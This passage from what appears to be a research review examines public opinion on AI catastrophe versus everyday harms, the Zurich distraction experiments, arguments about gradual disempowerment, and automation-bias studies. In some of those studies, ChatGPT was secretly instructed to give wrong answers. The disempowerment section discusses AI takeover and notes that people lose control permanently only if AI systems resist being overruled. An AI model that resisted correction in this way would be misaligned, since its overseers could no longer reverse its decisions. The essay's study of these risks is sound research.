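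Asking what worries people *most* is an even weaker guide to what they think is probable. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that someone will use AI in a devastating attack and a 10% chance of an AI takeover. On Quinnipiac's question, one might choose misuse because it is more likely, while the other chooses takeover because nobody could recover from it. A third person who thinks both chances are practically zero still has to choose one or volunteer an answer that the pollster didn't offer.

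People can also rank a danger low and still think it alarmingly likely. An earlier American survey, which Rethink Priorities cites in its later work on Britain, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%. Yet in April 2023 only 4% considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. A typical respondent could consistently hold both views if they thought nuclear war was even more likely to cause extinction.

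That 15% is only a rough measure of what people believe, because most have little practice putting numbers on events that have never happened. A person who means "unlikely, but not impossible" may write 10% where a professional forecaster would write 0.5%. Rethink Priorities worries that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

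### What people name without prompting

The strongest prompt in most of these polls is the mention of AI itself. For its British survey, Rethink Priorities left it out. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024 it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. A language model sorted the answers into categories and people checked the sorting. After weighting, the estimates for the British public were:

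- climate change, 58%
- nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 42%
- pandemics, 37%
- asteroids and other cosmic events, 25%
- natural disasters, 10%
- AI or robots, 9%

YouGov had asked the British a similar question in 2023, but gave them a list of causes and let them choose up to three. AI was chosen by 17%, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in the later survey. Other causes didn't benefit from the list in the same way. Climate change got only 38%, probably because YouGov's respondents chose about two causes on average, while almost everyone in the later survey named three. AI's higher figure is more striking because YouGov's respondents made fewer choices. The surveys were a year apart, but public attention to AI had hardly faded in between.

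Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the danger plausible. Or they may think of it but not name it because they worry it sounds silly, in which case seeing it on an official list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer. The second explanation fits skluug's suspicion that people who take AI risk seriously are embarrassed by how much it sounds like a film.

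The 2023 American survey indirectly tested for that embarrassment. People who won't admit to an odd belief may still attribute it to others, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% of respondents called it that likely themselves. The gap could mean that some people were hiding their belief, or just that respondents were bad at guessing what others think. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell which.

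AI also ranked low outside Britain. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked Americans and people in the Netherlands a similar open question, and about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. These surveys all date from 2024 or earlier. The American figure is probably higher after September 2026, but the September polls can't show whether it is, because their questions named the danger.

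When pollsters ask open-ended questions about AI's safety rather than about extinction, people raise more ordinary problems. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. When people explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that there is too little control and regulation. Machines turning on people was not one of the main reasons, although respondents could have named it.

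### Which failures people recognise

Careful users need to know more than that AI produces inaccurate information. The August 2025 Carnegie Mellon study by Li and colleagues found that people were more aware of wrong outputs than of developers' choices. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half read only the situation, such as a cook asking for a nut-free recipe, and had to say what could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (the recipe contained a cereal with nuts in it) and judged how likely something similar was in real life.

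Among the answers to the first version, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination. Participants seldom mentioned malicious use or companies' failure to be open about what a model can't do. In the Quinnipiac poll, by contrast, 52% put harmful use by humans first. The results probably differ because people who imagine asking for a recipe think about the recipe, while people who hear "harm to humanity" think about criminals and governments.

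The study's results on over-reliance are mixed. Li and colleagues' initial list of failure types didn't include over-reliance, but they added it because participants kept bringing it up. So some people think of it unprompted, though less often than wrong outputs. Participants also tended to rate failures in how people use AI as more likely than failures in the systems themselves. Everyone who read about classmates handing in essays written by the chatbot rated this as very likely.

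Most scenarios cast the participant as Waso's user, and Li and colleagues suspect that this made people less inclined to see the user as a source of harm. A few scenarios described a lack of checking, including one in which the participant is a lawyer who copies the chatbot's research into court filings without reading it. Even there, a participant can agree that this happens without believing that they would do it themselves. Of those who used generative AI, 57.4% considered themselves proficient.

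Participants mostly looked to others to deal with the harms, and few thought of their own checking as one of the main safeguards. When Li and colleagues asked who should address the harms, 48.9% named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Only 11.6% named users, often saying that users should verify what the system tells them. People could name more than one group, and nearly 30% wanted several to share the job. The question covered AI's harms in general, many of which no user could prevent.

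These participants were unusually familiar with AI. Of them, 93% used it, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. When explaining their opinion of what AI can do, 54.8% said only positive things, and one called it "non biased and fact based".

The scenarios probably made participants more alert. When an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues asked about chatbot risks in the abstract, people considered most of them unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Li and colleagues found that people considered most of the failures and consequences likely, and attribute this to the concrete stories. One participant, who had used AI for recipes before, said they would not do so for a guest with a nut allergy because a mistake could be fatal. This person knew that AI makes mistakes and adjusted to the stakes, as appropriate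 reliance requires. But the scenario had pointed out the allergy, in a survey about what could go wrong.

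## The Zurich headline experiments: does talk of catastrophe hide everyday harm?

The distraction hypothesis became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they call the harms of AI "real and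 present" and attribute them to the people and companies that deploy it.

Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, put it more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

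The editors of the journal *Nature* took the same side that June in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024) quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

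Myers West and the *Nature* editors worried mainly about regulators and companies. A parliament could spend its only AI debate of the year on extinction even if the public stayed just as concerned about biased software. Other critics make a claim about the public. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who blame technology leaders, and the reporters who give them a platform, for turning attention away from present risks. An experiment with news headlines can test the claim about the public much better than the one about parliaments.

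The word "distraction" also assumes that catastrophe deserves less attention than it gets. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, and he doubts that *Nature* had the expertise to be confident that the risk is that low. His argument seems right, but it doesn't settle how a regulator should divide time between catastrophic and everyday risks, and Price wants people to work on both.

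The two camps may have similar values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

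### What participants read and how they answered

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in April 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

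Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

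Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The test of the distraction hypothesis rests on three ratings:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause a problem or be capable of causing it
- likelihood, or how probable an outcome is within the next ten years
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it occurred

In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK about likelihood and impact separately, and in June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans.

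In the June study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Even people who had just read about catastrophe were more concerned about immediate harms. Oddly, participants rated the impact of both kinds of risk about the same. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 left no room to rate extinction far worse than losing a job, or perhaps people didn't take the catastrophes literally.

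The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, sums this up as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". But the three questions were about how probable and serious the harms were, not how afraid people felt.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. With 69 hypotheses across the three studies, some results would look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant.

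| Rating | Study (2024) | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
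| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly and only one fell, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right.

That one fall is the largest change on any of the ten-point scales. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the result only just missed significance. The June study didn't reproduce it. That study was larger, and its participants rated every statement, while those in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, so the June estimate should be more reliable. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in June was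 probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large immediate distraction effect among Americans, but they don't rule out a small one. British participants took part only in May, so nobody has checked whether the fall would recur among them.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to fears of extinction, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, given the May result. The post also objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" in her announcement of the paper, and points out that any bias she had would have favoured the distraction hypothesis. Its title suggests a plausible reason for the findings, that people who hear AI is dangerous in one way become readier to believe it is dangerous in others. In the February study, the catastrophe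 headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which fits this idea, but the evidence for that rise was weaker in June.

The "Doomsday" articles in the study by Hou and colleagues provide a loose check, because they hardly changed readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers. The data were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect on those views than if they had one. However, the questions measured whether readers thought AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other people, not whether they worried about it.

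### What five headlines can't show

Participants rated the risks once, just after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether months of alarming coverage would reduce concern about present harms. They also could not detect one of the more believable forms of distraction, in which a newspaper with limited space may run a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty benefits system. The catastrophe headlines in the experiments didn't displace anything, because the control group had nothing to read.

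The same problem applies to politicians' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the Zurich results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Some policy writers see the two concerns as competing for time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025, and welcomes this, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent.

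*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks more directly at the political claim that talk of existential risk causes politicians to focus on the future, which could draw effort away from current harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside the talk of catastrophe. But both could grow when interest in AI is rising generally, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition. To settle this, a researcher would need something like the random assignment used in Zurich, which isn't feasible with parliaments.

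The experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a petition for responsible AI development to sign, but signing a petition is very different from checking a chatbot's answer before using it. The immediate harms the paper emphasises are bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems. Of these, misinformation is the closest to over-reliance.

The fieldwork ended in June 2024, more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in and the rise in fear that polls recorded in 2026. Five headlines about extinction may have been fairly new to a reader in 2024. If the experiment were repeated today, the control group would already have read many like them, so the effect of five more could be harder to detect. Catastrophe may also now seem close enough to compete with present harms in a way it didn't before.

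### Which warnings make people want to act

A warning can leave other worries intact and still not persuade anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They support AI regulation and hope to mobilise the public for it. They surveyed 1,063 people online on 20–21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

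Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, so a typical message came up three or four times per person. This method prevents people from calling every message very important.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says this held "across all demographics", but in its results existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

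Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced, but they admit they have no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal as a topic, even though they are also catastrophic. People have seen pictures of what such weapons do, so this result makes explanations based on what people can personally relate to more plausible than a simple aversion to disaster.

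The scores only rank the messages against one another, so they can't show whether a message about jobs or extinction would make a person sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health average. The respondents came from online panels, though Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the data by age, education, 2024 vote and other characteristics. Like the Zurich experiments, the test took place before the events of 2026.

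If extinction is the theme that mobilises people least, talk of it probably isn't drawing many campaigners away from other AI problems. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using everyday concerns to help prevent catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

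### A talk at Harvard

Longer exposure to the argument that AI could cause human extinction can change minds, at least among people who choose to attend a talk about it. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

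Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but that group is too small to establish a pattern.

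This was an unusual audience. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 without the assumption about unimpeded companies. The matched sample covers only half of the roughly 180 people who came. The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote it. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

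The survey is a limited test of the distraction hypothesis, mainly because it had no question about present harms. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war rose from 93% to 96%, but someone can agree with that without giving up any other concern.

### Losing control through small acts of delegation

All of this research treats catastrophe and present harm as separate subjects. In the Zurich data, people's answers also fell into two clusters, one for existential risks and one for immediate risks. Some researchers think separating the two is a mistake, because people could lose control of AI through a long series of ordinary decisions to hand things over to it.

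In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system overpowering humanity. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

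*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't need a collapse. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of this work, competition pushes organisations to use it, including for decisions.
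3. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people lose the power that came from being able to withhold their work.
4. Losses in one area make others worse. A company enriched by AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, for example, and AI-made media can influence what voters want.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

This is close to the delegation in *Terminator 2* without the war that follows. Humans would lose control just as permanently as in a takeover, though this doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of one, because the AI systems need not rebel or act against anyone.

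Some work on present harms may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent threats of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could affect the risk of catastrophe from other sources without becoming superintelligent.

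The most serious objection is that people would notice and take their decisions back. A company that regrets letting AI choose its suppliers can put a manager in charge again. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, users could even ask them to watch for a loss of human influence and help stop it. On this view, people lose control for good only if AI systems resist being overruled, which is the familiar danger of takeover.

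Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or an army that goes back to slower human decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't. Competition may therefore make it very hard for all of them to reverse a choice that each could reverse alone. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, because governments have sometimes restrained competition for everyone's benefit, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Voters still had power over those governments, however, and the argument depends on people losing that power before they see a reason to use it, which no one has shown would happen.

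On this argument, handing work to an AI system is a step towards catastrophe only when it leaves nobody able to do the work, spot the error or overrule the system. Some everyday harms don't involve that loss of control. A million people could follow bad chatbot recipes, and each of them could still throw the dinner away.

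## Experiments with wrong advice: why people follow a machine that errs

People can reject bad advice only after noticing that it is bad. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice by giving them a helpful machine and planting mistakes in its output.

### A flight simulator and a fire alarm

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could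 miss events or give bad instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or about 41% (the NASA report's discussion implies 35%), while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

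These students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. According to the 1999 article's abstract, people without the computer did better, but in the NASA report this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

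In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a faulty robot in what looked like a real emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

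All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Some people then questioned its directions, but others still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' own alternative explanations. Participants may have guessed that they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In the main experiment, the robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it wasn't clearly a mistake.

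### Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender"

Chatbots allow a more exact test, because an experimenter can control which answers are wrong and give them to hundreds of people. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind at the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave were looking for what they call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but still think about the result.

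Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

A chat window beside each puzzle ran ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer.

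In the first experiment, which took place in a laboratory, 238 people had the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with the assistant consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The table shows the results of this experiment and of the third, which tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful.

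| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The 80% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because they often give the same wrong answers unaided. In the first experiment, a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, averaged over all puzzles, including those on which participants never opened the chat. If the assistant made no difference to those, accuracy fell by about 27 points when participants consulted it. So of every 80 wrong answers they followed, only about 27 replaced a right answer.

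This also makes "surrender" a doubtful name for some of the behaviour. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a participant took from the assistant as surrender, which gives 73% of the relevant cases across the three experiments. But the count includes someone who wrongly worked out that the ball cost 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree, even though that person had thought about the puzzle, if not well enough.

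Even an assistant that was wrong about half the time seems to have helped a little. In the first experiment, people who had the assistant got about 51% right, averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, compared with 46% for those working alone. Less predictable errors might have been easier to catch, or they might have misled more of the people who would otherwise have been right.

The results on confidence are more worrying. People with the assistant were only about 5 points more accurate than people without it, but they rated their confidence 12 points higher (77% compared with 65%). Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right. This is some of the best evidence that people underestimate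 the harm of over-trust, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it.

Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If those percentages cover all the questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%, mostly from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. The underlying paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that this happened even when people had an incentive to be accurate.

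### What time pressure, money and feedback changed

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the assistant more. In their second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those people did worse overall, but they followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% versus 75%). Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender, but they base this on comparing the wrong answers people followed with the ones they corrected. The deadline mainly reduced the corrections, because people who rejected a wrong answer often had no time to find the right one.

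The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, was more encouraging. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted a faulty assistant, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

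They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 46% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64% without it. Overall, they got about 63% right with the assistant, so it didn't help them. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both. Feedback is also much scarcer outside a laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for a year that the answer was wrong, if at all.

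The puzzles are a narrow test, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. The experimenters chose puzzles that trick people, mistakes had almost no consequences for participants, and each person took part only once. Participants also had some reason to expect an assistant supplied by a university to work. Trained clinicians treating a patient might be more careful.

### Doctors and faulty suggestions

Medical studies suggest that expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but doesn't fully prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

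| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compares this with their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, not with the accuracy of radiologists working alone, so some of the drop probably reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. The experimenters also simulated the AI system, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using one that was wrong 30% of the time.

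A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

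Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. The flawed set also lowered the share of cases in which a doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows the effect of bad advice compared with good advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

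*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulation in which incorrect AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided baseline. Correct advice raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten". The review describes this as a rise in probability, but the figure probably refers to odds, since anyone already right more than 10% of the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right.

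In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors perform better but did not help specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the model's answers were biased. The doctors who benefit most from AI advice may therefore also be the least able to spot when it is wrong.

Wrong computer advice has also affected real patients, though the technology was older. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That acceptance rate is far below the rates in most of the experiments, but these errors could put patients on blood thinners they didn't need.

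### Why people don't catch the errors

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, which can reinforce one another. Checking a machine's answers takes effort, and this seems less worthwhile each time an unchecked answer turns out fine. When a wrong answer is as fluent as the earlier ones, users see no sign that they should check it. They may also check less because the machine seems partly responsible for any error.

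Lack of effort is the best-supported explanation. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had something to gain by it, although the feedback they received may have contributed. People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait called need for cognition, also did better when the assistant was wrong. Similarly, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, of the traits on its scale of susceptibility to persuasion, a low need for cognition had the clearest link with being persuaded. According to the medical education review, people also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

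Effort can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displayed the word "Verify" beside each instruction for half the participants. Neither measure reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Students who were taught about the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But this teaching had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. It seems easier to teach people to question a machine's advice than to look for events it hasn't reported.

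A record of success plausibly lowers attention, but this is harder to confirm. Students with a mostly reliable aid missed far more unannounced events than students who had to watch the gauges themselves, so the aid clearly made them less watchful. To show that its record was the reason, an experimenter would have to vary the record. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions first, but the review doesn't mention a comparison group that went without them. Robinette and colleagues did vary the robot's record, and people followed it regardless, so a good record may encourage over-reliance but evidently isn't necessary for it.

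The theory about fluency has the least support, even though it is probably the one people most often apply to chatbots. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative. But their assistant always explained its answers confidently, so they couldn't compare it with a hesitant one. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. Fluency can't be necessary either, since people also followed a robot that used light-up arms instead of fluent language.

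Skitka did find some evidence that people share responsibility with the machine. After the first experiment, students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). These correlations don't show whether the attitude came before the errors, because students who had let the aid do the work would naturally say so afterwards.

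In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and she reports that a second person did not solve the problem in a parallel study of two-person pilot crews either. One possible reason is that each person left some of the watching to the other as well as to the machine. Another, in the student pairs, is that the co-pilot also had a stack of multiplication problems to do.

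### When people abandon a machine

Some experiments have found the opposite of automation bias. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake use it less afterwards, even when they should keep using it. But in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", which Shaw and Nave summarise as people often preferring an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

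These findings are compatible if seeing the mistake is what puts people off. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, people knew that the algorithm had erred, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants without feedback never learned which answers were wrong. Those who did get feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers and were more willing to follow correct ones, so feedback made them more selective without putting them off the assistant.

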